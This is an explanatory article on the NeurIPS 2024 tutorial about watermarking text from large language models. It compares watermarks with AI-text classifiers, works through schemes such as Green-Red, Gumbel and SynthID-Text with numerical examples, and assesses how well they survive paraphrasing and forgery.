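# The NeurIPS 2024 tutorial on watermarking large language models

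## What did the tutorial cover, and why did it favour watermarks?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from a list of likely continuations. A watermark is a statistical signal that the program puts into the text as it writes. Readers do not notice it, but anyone with the right secret key can test a passage for it. The name comes from papermaking. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, traces the practice to the thirteenth century, when makers put wire patterns into paper moulds to identify the mill. Digital watermarks of the 1990s protected finished pictures and recordings. The owner of a language model also controls how the text is produced, and recent methods use this control.

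Xuandong Zhao, Yu-Xiang Wang and Lei Li taught these methods in Vancouver in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference. NeurIPS (2024) set aside Tuesday, 10 December for tutorials, and the conference programme scheduled this one from 9:30 to noon. According to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2024 Tutorials* (Dai, Chen and Chechik, 2024), the organisers accepted 14 of 57 proposals, and roughly half of the 57 concerned language models. Zhao was at UC Berkeley, Wang at UC San Diego and Li at Carnegie Mellon. Wang and Li had supervised Zhao's doctoral work, and the three had invented several of the methods they presented, so they were advocating for the methods as well as teaching them.

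### The two sessions and their slides

The NeurIPS outline has four parts. Zhao gave the introduction and began the part on text watermarks, and Wang then covered the theory. Li covered model watermarks, which are signals meant to show that somebody has copied a model, and a conclusion followed. The same three had taught a longer version in Bangkok at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. The tutorial's website, *Watermarking for Large Language Model* (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2024), lists that session for 11 August, from 14:00 to 17:30. The ACL version had a fifth part, on detecting machine text without any watermark. The Vancouver slot was an hour shorter, which may be why the NeurIPS version left that part out.

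The only public deck from the NeurIPS tutorial, *Watermarking for Large Language Models*, has 34 slides. It covers the introduction and Zhao's share of the text part, and ends with the handover to Wang. The public ACL slides cover all five parts: the introduction, Wang's part on text watermarks, model watermarks, detection without watermarks and the conclusion. The best guide to what Wang and Li taught in Vancouver is therefore the outline, together with the slides they had used in Bangkok four months earlier.

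### How a model writes and how a detector errs

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A formula named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(u(y)/T) / Σ exp(u(v)/T)

Here u(y) is the logit of token y, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

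Zhao's example at NeurIPS was the sentence "Vancouver has nice ___". If the vocabulary held only the four tokens on the slide, a temperature of 1 would give these values:

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| beaches | 2.24 | 9.39 | 0.524 |
| restaurants | 1.73 | 5.64 | 0.315 |
| people | 1.01 | 2.75 | 0.153 |
| shoes | −1.98 | 0.14 | 0.008 |

(The slide itself gives probabilities of 0.414, 0.329, 0.249 and 0.006, which do not follow from its logits at any temperature.) At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "beaches" rises to 0.69, so the next token is less uncertain. Entropy is the usual measure of this uncertainty. A watermark depends on it because it works by steering a choice that would otherwise be random.

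Watermark detectors and ordinary AI detectors both compute a score for a passage and flag the passage if the score passes a threshold. A detector's false positive rate is the probability that it flags text it should leave alone, which is human writing for an ordinary AI detector and unwatermarked text for a watermark detector. Its true positive rate is the share of target texts that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. In *Who Writes What* (2025), the free detector Fast-DetectGPT flagged 47.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7% at 0.95. A true positive rate therefore means little without the matching false positive rate, so researchers commonly fix the false positive rate, often at 1%, before they compare detectors.

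### The harms, and the remedies Zhao rejected

At both sessions Zhao listed fake news, bogus case law, malware, scams, plagiarism and leaks of private data as risks of language models. Another slide covered model collapse, in which models get worse when developers train them on text from earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues described this decline in *Nature* in 2024. The slides also cited the White House commitments on AI safety as a reason to detect machine text.

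A watermark would help with some of these more than others. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues point out that current scam campaigns send much the same message to many people, which makes them easy to filter, whereas a model can write a different message for each victim. Developers who want to keep generated text out of their training data could also use a reliable watermark. It would help less with malware and leaked data, which do the same damage whoever wrote them, and the survey leaves both out of its list of uses.

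Readers can't reliably tell whether a machine wrote a text. Zhao showed the audience a verse of Lydia Maria Child's 1844 Thanksgiving poem beside a machine's imitation and asked which was which. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) provide better evidence than this quiz in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They had admissions officers rate essays from "very likely human" to "very likely AI", and the ratings scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether it wrote a text is even less reliable. In a talk between the two sessions, *Watermarking and Detecting AI Generation*, Li (2024) recalled a class at Texas A&M University–Commerce whose diplomas the university temporarily withheld after a professor asked ChatGPT whether it had written the students' assignments.

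Zhao then went through three technical remedies. A provider could make the model open every answer with a phrase such as "As a large language model". Anyone can delete the phrase, so it wouldn't stop people who mean to deceive.

A provider could instead store everything its model writes and search the store for a suspect passage, for example with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. In August Zhao objected to the expense and the loss of privacy, and in December added open-source models as a further objection. According to the survey by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, keeping the records would take a great deal of storage and require many companies to cooperate, and it could expose private conversations. An open-source model runs on its user's own machine, where no provider sees the output. This last objection also applies to watermarks, because whoever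 runs the model can leave out the watermarking step.

### Were the classifiers really so bad?

The remaining remedy is a classifier, a program that estimates from the wording alone whether a machine wrote a text. Some classifiers are trained on collections of human and machine writing. Others, called zero-shot, use a language model's probabilities. DetectGPT, a zero-shot method covered in the ACL slides, makes small changes to a passage and checks whether they lower its probability under the model. It is based on the idea that a model's own text, unlike human text, sits near a local peak of probability, where almost any change makes it less probable.

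At NeurIPS, Zhao put his objections to classifiers as three questions: "Too many false positives?", "Out-of-distribution data?" and "AI development?" The second concerns text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the third concerns new models that write differently from old ones. Wang had been blunter in Bangkok, with a slide that read "AI classifiers can never be reliable enough to work". OpenAI had already withdrawn its own classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

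The presenters also had their own measurements. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tested seven detectors on seven kinds of writing, some of it in Spanish, French and Chinese, using datasets and models that were new to the detectors. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best detector, Binoculars, caught 58% of the machine texts, and the worst, T5Sentinel, caught 3%. Suppose a university checks 1,000 human-written essays and 100 generated ones. At these rates, Binoculars would flag 58 of the generated essays and 10 of the human ones, so about one accusation in seven would be false. With T5Sentinel, ten in thirteen would be false. Asking the models to sound human made little difference, but machine rewrites of human text were harder to catch. The test included no commercial detectors, which is an important limitation.

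Later work supports Zhao on free detectors. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tests detectors on Kazakh, a good example of unfamiliar data. One widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of the human passages and generally rated human writing as more likely to be machine-made than actual machine writing. On AI development, *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that Fast-DetectGPT, again at 1% false positives, caught about 81% of the news text from Llama2-13B, a 2023 model, and 2% of the news text from GPT-5-Chat.

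The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero now do much better than the tutorial suggested. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither flagged any of the 200 human texts, and both caught every text from three recent models. However, a detector with a true false positive rate of 1% would still flag none of 200 human texts 13% of the time. Isley and colleagues had a larger sample of nearly 7,500 applications to a master's programme, each with several essays, and GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three years before ChatGPT. Wang had cited a 2023 finding by Liang and colleagues that detectors were biased against non-native writers of English, but Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English test. "Too many false positives" is therefore no longer a fair description of how the best products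 perform on untouched human prose in English.

Pangram and GPTZero still have weaknesses. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested both on the abstracts of scholarly papers for *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Neither flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. But when a model had reworded an author's abstract, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%, depending on the period. Both also missed nearly all the machine text that the team had first put through software made to disguise it. The two detectors sometimes disagree as well. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues compared them on 1,000 newspaper articles for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), and the verdicts differed on 118. In 108 of those, Pangram's verdict was AI and GPTZero's was human.

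I would not count the reworded abstracts wholly against classifiers, since a watermark has the same trouble.

If a student writes an essay and a watermarked model polishes it, the polished version will carry the watermark. The watermark is evidence only of who chose the words, so it doesn't show whether the ideas were the student's.

The better argument for watermarks, which Wang made in Bangkok, is that their false positive rate can be limited for each passage, while a classifier's is only an average over some collection of texts. The classifier's rate may be 0.1% for the collection and far higher for one person with an unusual style, and nobody can work out the rate for an untested kind of writing. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues add that the error rates reported for classifiers typically do not fall below one in a thousand. If a watermark's secret key is drawn at random, the probability that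 the detector flags any given passage written without knowledge of the key stays below a limit the designer can set in advance, whatever the writer's language, style or schooling. But a company draws its key once and keeps it, so a passage wrongly flagged under that key will be wrongly flagged every time.

This guarantee covers only text from models whose owners apply a watermark. Li granted in the November talk that classifiers "have merits", because they need no cooperation from whoever runs the model. Tufts and colleagues had left watermarks out of their comparison because watermarks do need that cooperation, and called text without a watermark the most common kind and the greatest threat. So a watermark cannot replace a classifier for a teacher who has an essay of unknown origin. It can only be used to test, with a known risk of error, whether the text came from one particular watermarked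 model.

### A pair of procedures and four criteria

Zhao and Wang defined a watermarking scheme as two procedures. Watermark(M) takes a language model M and returns a modified model M̂ and a detection key k. Detect(k, y) takes the key and a sequence of tokens y and returns 1 or 0. The methods in the tutorial differ in how they modify the model. For instance, the Green-Red watermark raises the probability of a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary, and the Gumbel watermark replaces the random numbers used in sampling.

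In the slides, Zhao explains an output of 0 as "human-generated", which is too strong. In Wang's more careful statistical version, the null hypothesis (the assumption the detector tests) is only that y did not come from M̂. A person may have written y, but it may also have come from the original model M without its watermark, or from another company's model. Zhao correctly describes the Green-Red detector's negative result as "no evidence".

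Wang judged schemes by quality, detectability, robustness and security. Quality means that the watermark should not make the text worse. One can measure this directly, by how well the text serves its purpose, or by how much the probabilities of M̂ differ from those of M. In the second case, it matters whether the probabilities stay close for every key or only on average over all keys.

Detectability covers both false alarms and misses. The designer can control the false alarms, but the misses depend on the text's entropy, or how unpredictable it is. Wang contrasted a request for a rant about peer review with a request to repeat "Goal!" 500 times like a football commentator. The rant could go in countless directions, which leaves plenty of room for a signal, while the commentator's text leaves practically none, and a better detector would not change that.

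A watermark is robust if it survives changes to the text. Wang stressed that this matters even when nobody is trying to cheat, because people crop, rearrange and improve what a model gives them. Anyone claiming robustness also has to say which changes the claim covers. Wang measured changes by edit distance, the number of small alterations that separate one text from another, since nobody should expect a detector to recognise a text that its user has completely rewritten.

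Security concerns an attacker who studies the watermark. The attacker may want to evade detection or to produce text that falsely tests positive, called spoofing, which could put a company's watermark on text its model didn't generate. The criterion's wording changed between the sessions. In August, Zhao required that the key be hard for an attacker to guess. By December, the requirement was that watermarked content be hard for anyone to produce without the key. This is a stronger requirement, because a forger may manage to imitate the pattern without recovering the key. Lecture slides from UC San Diego, where Wang teaches, combine the two requirements.

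Wang added two practical conditions. The detector should work without calling the language model, and the watermarked model should need no more time or memory than the original.

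## How do the watermarks it taught work?

The tutorial concentrated on two watermarks, Green-Red and Gumbel, and dealt with several others more briefly.

### The Green-Red watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) starts with a strict rule. Before each token, the program randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and it may choose only green tokens. Someone who doesn't know the lists would pick a red token about half the time, so even 16 green tokens in a row are strong evidence of the watermark. The rule causes problems when the text leaves no real choice of token. After "Barack", the next token is almost always "Obama", but the rule would forbid "Obama" half the time.

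They therefore softened the rule. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and then applies softmax as usual. Zhao's example from the NeurIPS slides of *Watermarking for Large Language Models*, "Vancouver has nice ___", shows the effect. Suppose that "restaurants" and "shoes" are green and that δ = 2, which multiplies exp(logit) by about 7.4 for those two tokens:

| Token | List | New logit | exp(new logit) | Old probability | New probability |
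|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beaches | red | 2.24 | 9.39 | 0.524 | 0.171 |
| restaurants | green | 3.73 | 41.68 | 0.315 | 0.760 |
| people | red | 1.01 | 2.75 | 0.153 | 0.050 |
| shoes | green | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.008 | 0.019 |

The probability of "restaurants" rises from about 0.31 to 0.76, while "shoes" stays unlikely although it is green. The probabilities of near-certain tokens hardly change. If "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 and is red, its probability stays at least 0.93.

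To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists from the key and counts the green tokens. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary and n the number of tokens, it computes

z = (greens − γn) / √(nγ(1−γ))

The z-score measures how far the green token count is from the expected count, in standard deviations. With 200 tokens, 150 of them green, and γ = 0.5, z is 50/7.07, or about 7.1. Unwatermarked text would reach that by chance less than once in a trillion times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 and requires at least 129 green tokens out of 200. With δ = 2, their watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens and 98.4% passed the threshold, compared with 76.7% at δ = 1.

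The lists can change from token to token. In the version by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the program feeds the preceding token into a hash, a function that produces a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input. That number determines the split. The list after "nice" differs from the list after "has", and the detector can rebuild both from the preceding tokens. Mixing a secret key into the hash keeps outsiders from rebuilding them too. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) simplified this to a single green list for all positions, called the Unigram watermark. A watermark with a fixed list survives editing better, but an attacker can learn the list more easily.

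To limit how much the boost can harm the text, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues proved a bound on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the boost. For every prompt and every green list, the divergence per token is at most min{δ, δ²/8}. With δ = 2 the bound is 0.5 nats (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural), close to the actual value of 0.47 in the Vancouver example. The bound is much less informative about a whole passage because divergences add up from token to token. After 200 tokens it is 100 nats, which would allow very bad writing.

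The evidence for whole passages is experimental and mixed. Crowd workers rated LLaMA-7B texts for Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, giving watermarked passages an average of 3.665 out of 5 and unwatermarked ones 3.660. But in *Permute-and-Flip*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2024) found that the Green-Red watermark raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B's continuations of web text from 12.5 to 16.6. Perplexity is higher when a text is less predictable to a model, so the watermark does change the text measurably, even if those raters did not score it lower.

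### The Gumbel watermark

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, devised the Gumbel watermark in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI, before ChatGPT came out, as Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment*. It relies on a fact from 1948. Instead of computing the softmax probabilities and drawing from them, one can add independent random noise to each token's score and take the largest sum:

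y = argmax [u(y)/T + G(y)], with G(y) = −log(−log r(y))

Here r(y) is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each token, and noise of this form follows the Gumbel distribution. Each token is then chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

An ordinary program gets the numbers r from a random number generator. The watermarked program computes them from the secret key and the last few tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 the key gives these numbers for the Vancouver example:

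| Token | Logit | r | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beaches | 2.24 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 2.05 |
| restaurants | 1.73 | 0.85 | 1.82 | 3.55 |
| people | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.68 |
| shoes | −1.98 | 0.95 | 2.97 | 0.99 |

"Restaurants" wins. "Shoes" has the highest r, but its logit is too low for that to matter.

The detector has neither the prompt nor the logits. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −log(1−r). A token with r = 0.85 scores 1.90, and one with r = 0.5 scores 0.69. In unwatermarked text, the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the score per token has a mean and standard deviation of 1. In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high r, so the total is larger.

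### Why entropy decides

How much larger depends on the entropy of the draws. Zhao, Li and Wang give a lower limit, which they credit to Aaronson. Over n scored tokens,

expected score ≥ n + (π²/6 − 1) × (sum of the entropies)

The factor in brackets is about 0.645. For 200 scored tokens with 1 nat of entropy each, roughly the uncertainty in the Vancouver example, unwatermarked text would score 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. Watermarked text would average at least 329, about nine standard deviations higher. At 0.1 nats per token, the guaranteed average excess is only about 13, less than one standard deviation. A detector with a 1% false positive rate needs a score of about 234, so it could miss most such texts.

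Longer texts help, but slowly, because the signal grows with n while the noise grows with √n. If the entropy is a tenth as high, detection therefore needs about a hundred times as much text. At an entropy of 0.1 nats, the guaranteed average reaches the 1% threshold only when the text has more than 1,300 tokens.

Wang's request to repeat "Goal!" 500 times is the extreme case. After the first few repetitions, the next token is practically certain and is chosen whatever its r is, so the expected score per token is 1, the same as for unwatermarked text. The Green-Red watermark has the same problem, because adding δ barely changes a near-certain token's probability. One of the passages that Kirchenbauer and colleagues failed to detect, with z = −1.13, was a sports story that the model had reproduced almost word for word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives a more ordinary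 example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work in which only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia".

Both watermarks were harder to detect in chatbot answers than in continuations of web text. When Zhao, Li and Wang had Llama-2-7B continue web text at temperature 1, detectors with a 1% false positive rate caught about 99% of the passages for both the Green-Red and the Gumbel watermark. When the chat version of the model answered questions, the Gumbel detector caught 86% and the Green-Red detector 60%. The answers had far lower perplexity, which suggests lower entropy. An operator can make the Green-Red watermark easier to detect by raising δ, but this lowers the quality of the text. The Gumbel watermark has no such setting, so the operator would have to raise the temperature.

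Better models may make this harder. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) notes that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. Cryptographers are still working on the problem, but *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) still requires some entropy for a watermark that is both undetectable without the key and robust.

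### False positives and repeated words

Low entropy causes missed detections, but the random choice of key limits false positives. With γ = 0.5, a random key makes each token of a fixed text green or red as if by a coin toss. Because this holds for any text, Wang called the false positive rate "distribution-free" in the Bangkok slides of *Watermarking for Large Language Models*. However, the text must have no connection with the key, which excludes essays that quote a watermarked answer and forgeries by someone who has studied the model's output.

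The z-score also treats the coin tosses as independent, which they are not if words repeat. Wang illustrated this with the opening of Poe's "The Raven", where "rapping", "tapping" and "chamber door" recur. With a fixed green list, a word has the same colour every time. Suppose a text of 200 tokens consists of 20 different words, each used ten times. If 13 of the 20 are green, the text has 130 green tokens and passes the threshold of z = 4. At least 13 of the words would be green under 13% of all keys, whereas the nominal rate of passing the threshold is 3 in 100,000.

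Making the lists depend on preceding tokens reduces false positives from repetition, because a token is only sure to get the same colour again if the tokens before it also repeat. Very repetitive text can still cause false positives. If a person typed "Goal!" 500 times, nearly every repetition would have the same context and so the same Gumbel score. A detector meant to have a 1% false positive rate would flag the text under roughly a third of all keys.

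The remedy is to count each combination of token and context only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend this, and Zhao's NeurIPS slides include it as an optional step. It should not be optional, because Zhao, Li and Wang derive an exact false positive rate for their own watermark only for texts with no repeated sequences of the relevant length.

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues also proved a theorem for the Unigram watermark in which the z-score threshold rises with the amount of repetition in the text. The theorem shows that the guarantee can hold for any text, but its constants are too large for ordinary use. For 200 distinct tokens and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a threshold of about 45, but z would be only 14 even if every token were green. In their experiments they used a threshold of 6, chosen by looking at the scores.

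### What "distortion-free" means

Wang demonstrated the idea with a biased coin, X, that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A second coin, X′, is 1 whenever Y, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is below 0.7. X′ looks the same as X to anyone who can't see Y, but anyone who knows Y can predict X′ with certainty. In a watermark, the key takes the place of Y. A watermark is distortion-free if, averaged over all keys, the model's outputs have the same distribution as they would without the watermark.

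The Gumbel watermark passes this test for each token, but the Green-Red watermark fails it. In the Vancouver example with δ = 2, "restaurants" has a probability of 0.76 when it and "shoes" are green, and 0.06 when the colours are reversed. The average is 0.41, but the original model gave "restaurants" a probability of 0.31.

But a company that always uses the same key never averages over keys. With a fixed key, the Gumbel watermark makes the draw deterministic, so the same prompt can produce the same text every time. In *Watermarking GenAI (Part 3) and Beyond*, Wang (2025) showed students at UC San Diego how this had affected their homework, which applied the watermark to a model that generates DNA sequences. One correct program could produce only four different sequences, and another produced the same sequence every time. DNA has four letters, so the four sequences probably came from a random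 first letter that determined the rest. The output became more varied when the program drew the first 20 tokens truly at random, or computed the noise from more of the preceding text.

A user would not notice any of this from a single answer, but asking for ten alternative slogans might produce the same one ten times. "Distortion-free" is therefore a weaker guarantee of quality than it sounds. The Green-Red limit of δ²/8 looks weaker, but it holds for any key the company draws.

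Dathathri and colleagues distinguish progressively stronger definitions, in which a scheme preserves the distribution of a single token, of a whole response, or of several responses together. Repetition is again the obstacle in each case, because the same context yields the same random numbers and text can fall into loops. They therefore leave out the watermark wherever the context has already occurred. Checking for repeated contexts only within one response preserves the distribution of single responses. Checking across many responses extends the guarantee to those responses together, but takes more computation and leaves fewer tokens to carry the signal.

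### Undetectable watermarks, Permute-and-Flip and SynthID-Text

Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir went furthest in this direction in 2023. Their program writes the opening of each response with ordinary randomness and keeps a running total of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave each chosen token. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) explains that this total, the empirical entropy, is roughly the number of random bits that went into the text. Once the total passes a threshold, the program computes the remaining random numbers from the key and the whole opening. An opening this improbable will practically never occur twice, so the random numbers will practically never repeat either. Without the key, no feasible computation can then distinguish the watermarked model from the original, however many questions one asks it.

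The drawback is that the opening carries no signal. If the threshold were 128 bits, reaching it would take 89 tokens at 1 nat each and almost 900 at 0.1 nats, and any shorter response would have no watermark. The detector must also try every point at which the watermark might begin, and an edit to the opening can ruin the watermark. According to *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), nobody had yet validated the scheme experimentally, and slow generation might make it impractical.

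Permute-and-Flip, the presenters' own method, replaces softmax. The program shuffles the vocabulary and goes through it token by token, tossing a biased coin for each. The chance of heads is exp((u(y) − u*)/T), where u(y) is the token's logit and u* is the highest logit, and the program writes the first token whose coin lands heads. This favours likely tokens more than softmax does. In the Vancouver example, "beaches" has a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.52. The procedure is equivalent to adding noise −log r to each score and choosing the token with the largest sum, so a key can supply r as before, and the detector adds up −log r.

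On web text, the Permute-and-Flip watermark had a perplexity of 8.3, compared with 11.4 for Gumbel, and nearly the same detection rate. On chat answers, its detection rate was 81%, compared with 86% for Gumbel. This is expected because a decoder that favours likely tokens leaves less entropy. The watermark preserves the distribution of the Permute-and-Flip decoder, which differs from that of softmax, so it suits only operators who want to use that decoder.

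SynthID-Text selects each token by a knockout tournament. Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in October 2024, and Anthropic has since adapted it for Claude. In Dathathri and colleagues' example, the program draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. The key and the last four tokens determine whether each token in the vocabulary gets a 0 or a 1 in each round. The candidate with the 1 advances, and a coin toss settles ties. After three rounds, the program writes the one token left.

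Their experiments mostly used 30 rounds, which would require a billion candidates, but a formula gives the same result without drawing them. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) states it for one round:

new p(w) = p(w) × (1 + g(w) − R)

Here g(w) is the token's 0 or 1, and R is the total probability of the tokens that have a 1. Suppose again that "restaurants" and "shoes" have a 1. Then R is 0.32, and the probability of "restaurants" rises from 0.31 to 0.53. If all the 0s and 1s are swapped, it falls to 0.10 instead. The average of these two results is the original probability, as it is for any token and any assignment of 0s and 1s. In Bangkok, Wang had asked the audience how to modify the Green-Red watermark to make it distortion-free, and one round of this tournament is one solution. Matches with more than two candidates give a stronger watermark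 but are not distortion-free.

For detection, Dathathri and colleagues average the 0s and 1s of the text's tokens over all rounds. This average should be near 0.5 for unwatermarked text and higher for watermarked text. Each round uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds add less. In their tests, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the Gumbel watermark, mainly at low entropy, and it reduced the variety of responses less. *MirrorMark* (2026) attributes the greater variety to the randomness that remains in the tournament once the key and the prompt are fixed.

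Dathathri and colleagues also offer a detector that learns from examples how to weigh the evidence. *TextSeal* (2026) rejects that detector for claims that may carry legal weight and prefers a test whose scores on unwatermarked text follow from a formula. The objection is fair because a trained detector's error rate, like a classifier's, depends on the examples used to calibrate it.

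## Does a watermark survive editing or model copying?

The Green-Red watermark survives editing as long as the text keeps enough green tokens to reach the detection threshold. In the example of 200 tokens with 150 green ones, the threshold of z = 4 requires 129 green tokens, which leaves 21 to spare. The Unigram watermark uses a fixed green list, so replacing a token affects only that token's colour. It therefore survives any 21 substitutions, even by an editor who knows the list and replaces only green tokens with red ones.

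If each green list depends on the preceding token, one substitution can change the colour of both the replaced token and the next one, whose list is now different. The watermark is then guaranteed to survive only 10 substitutions. If the lists depend on three preceding tokens, one substitution can change four colours, and the guarantee falls to 5 substitutions. Wang's rule in the Bangkok slides of *Watermarking for Large Language Models* was to divide the margin by m, the number of tokens that determine a colour, including the token itself. For SynthID-Text, which uses four preceding tokens, m is 5.

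These are worst cases. An editor who can't see the colours wastes many changes, because about half of the replacements turn out green anyway:

| Each green list depends on | Substitutions it always withstands | Random substitutions that bring the average down to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (Unigram) | 21 | about 84 |
| one preceding token | 10 | about 48 |
| three preceding tokens | 5 | about 25 |

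Zhao, Ananth and colleagues proved that a watermark stays detectable after a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, in any mix, even if the editor knows the green list. However, the bound in their paper omits a factor of √(γ(1−γ)). As printed, it guarantees detection after 34 edits in this example, but 34 well-chosen substitutions would bring z down to 2.3. With the factor restored, it guarantees detection after 17 edits, slightly fewer than a direct count gives.

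### Paraphrasing

The theorem measures changes by edit distance, which is a poor measure of paraphrasing. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues acknowledge that another model can replace most of the tokens and keep the meaning. Experiments are needed to determine how well a watermark survives such paraphrasing.

Zhao showed a paraphrasing experiment in the NeurIPS slides of *Watermarking for Large Language Models*. Before paraphrasing, the detectors for both Green-Red versions caught 100% of the watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. After ChatGPT paraphrased the texts, the detection rates fell to 86.6% and 56.5%. According to the paper by Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, the higher rate was for the Unigram watermark and the lower one for the version by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with one preceding token. LLaMA-7B wrote the texts as continuations of Wikipedia passages, cropped to 200 tokens,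 and the watermark settings were δ = 2 and γ = 0.5.

The paper also has results that the slide left out. The team repeated the test on answers to questions from Reddit, and tried two settings of DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, and BART, a model that summarises. These are the detection rates, again at 1% false positives:

| Rewriting | Wikipedia, Unigram | Wikipedia, one preceding token | Reddit, Unigram | Reddit, one preceding token |
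|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86.6% | 56.5% | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| DIPPER, less varied | 72.9% | 38.6% | 63.9% | 37.2% |
| DIPPER, more varied | 77.7% | 49.0% | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| BART | 59.0% | 34.2% | 65.6% | 45.7% |

The Unigram watermark did better every time, as the theory suggests. But the 86.6% on the slide was its best result in this comparison, and ChatGPT's rewriting removed the watermark from more than half of the Reddit answers. The rates also vary by model. With the larger LLaMA-13B, the Unigram detector caught 85.4% of the paraphrased Reddit answers and 78.3% of the Wikipedia continuations. Counting each distinct token only once, which makes false positives easier to control, lowered these rates to 77.3% and 67.9%.

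### Forgery

Because the list is fixed, anyone who collects enough watermarked text can notice which words turn up more often than usual and so learn part of the list. They may then be able to remove the watermark or spoof it. Wang told the Bangkok audience that the Unigram watermark was the most robust of its family "but also least secure".

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues tested whether an attacker could remove the watermark. Their simulated attacker could learn something about the list from 0.7 million tokens of watermarked text but could not recover it reliably. Even when the attacker had the complete list, automatic rewording lowered the detector's score only from 1.00 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The rewording also made the text much less fluent, raising its perplexity from 45 to 193. But it relied on a dictionary of synonyms, and a good language model would probably do less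 damage to the prose.

The experiment also does little to rule out forgery, which requires only partial knowledge of the tokens' colours. A forged text of 200 tokens needs only 129 green ones, so a forger who guesses colours correctly two times in three will usually succeed.

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues suggest replacing the green list from time to time, so that an attacker has less text from which to learn each list. The detector then has to try every list that was in use when the text might have been written. Trying ten lists raises a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 to about 3 in 10,000.

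Robustness can help a forger. If a passage still tests positive after any 21 substitutions, someone can change "safe" to "unsafe" in a genuine answer and the watermark will remain. Keeping the key secret does not prevent this. A positive test is therefore evidence that the model chose most of the words, but not that it made a particular statement. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, a paper at the same conference, Pang, Hu and colleagues found more generally that common design choices leave watermarks open to simple attacks, and concluded that designers face trade-offs between robustness, utility and usability.

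### Pseudorandom codes

The undetectable watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir hid its pattern from people who tried to learn it, but edits could easily destroy it. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn set out to make such a watermark robust to edits.

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. The simplest one repeats each bit, for instance by sending 11111 for 1. If two of the five bits change, the majority is still 1. Repetition is easy to spot, but a pseudorandom code tolerates errors while its codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* defines such a code as three procedures. One generates a secret key, another uses the key to encode a message, and the third either decodes the message or reports that there is no valid one.

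To watermark a text, the program takes its random numbers from a codeword rather than from a hash of the preceding tokens. The text tends to follow the codeword where several next tokens are plausible, but may depart from it where one token is nearly certain. The decoder treats these departures as errors, just like later edits. Substituting a token damages the codeword only at that position, so it does not disrupt the watermark in the tokens that follow.

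Christ and Gunn's watermark was the first undetectable one to tolerate a constant rate of errors, so the number of changes it can survive grows in proportion to the length of the text. It also survives cropping. Its secrecy relies on the assumed difficulty of certain mathematical problems, such as learning parity with noise, which involves finding a hidden rule from answers that are sometimes wrong.

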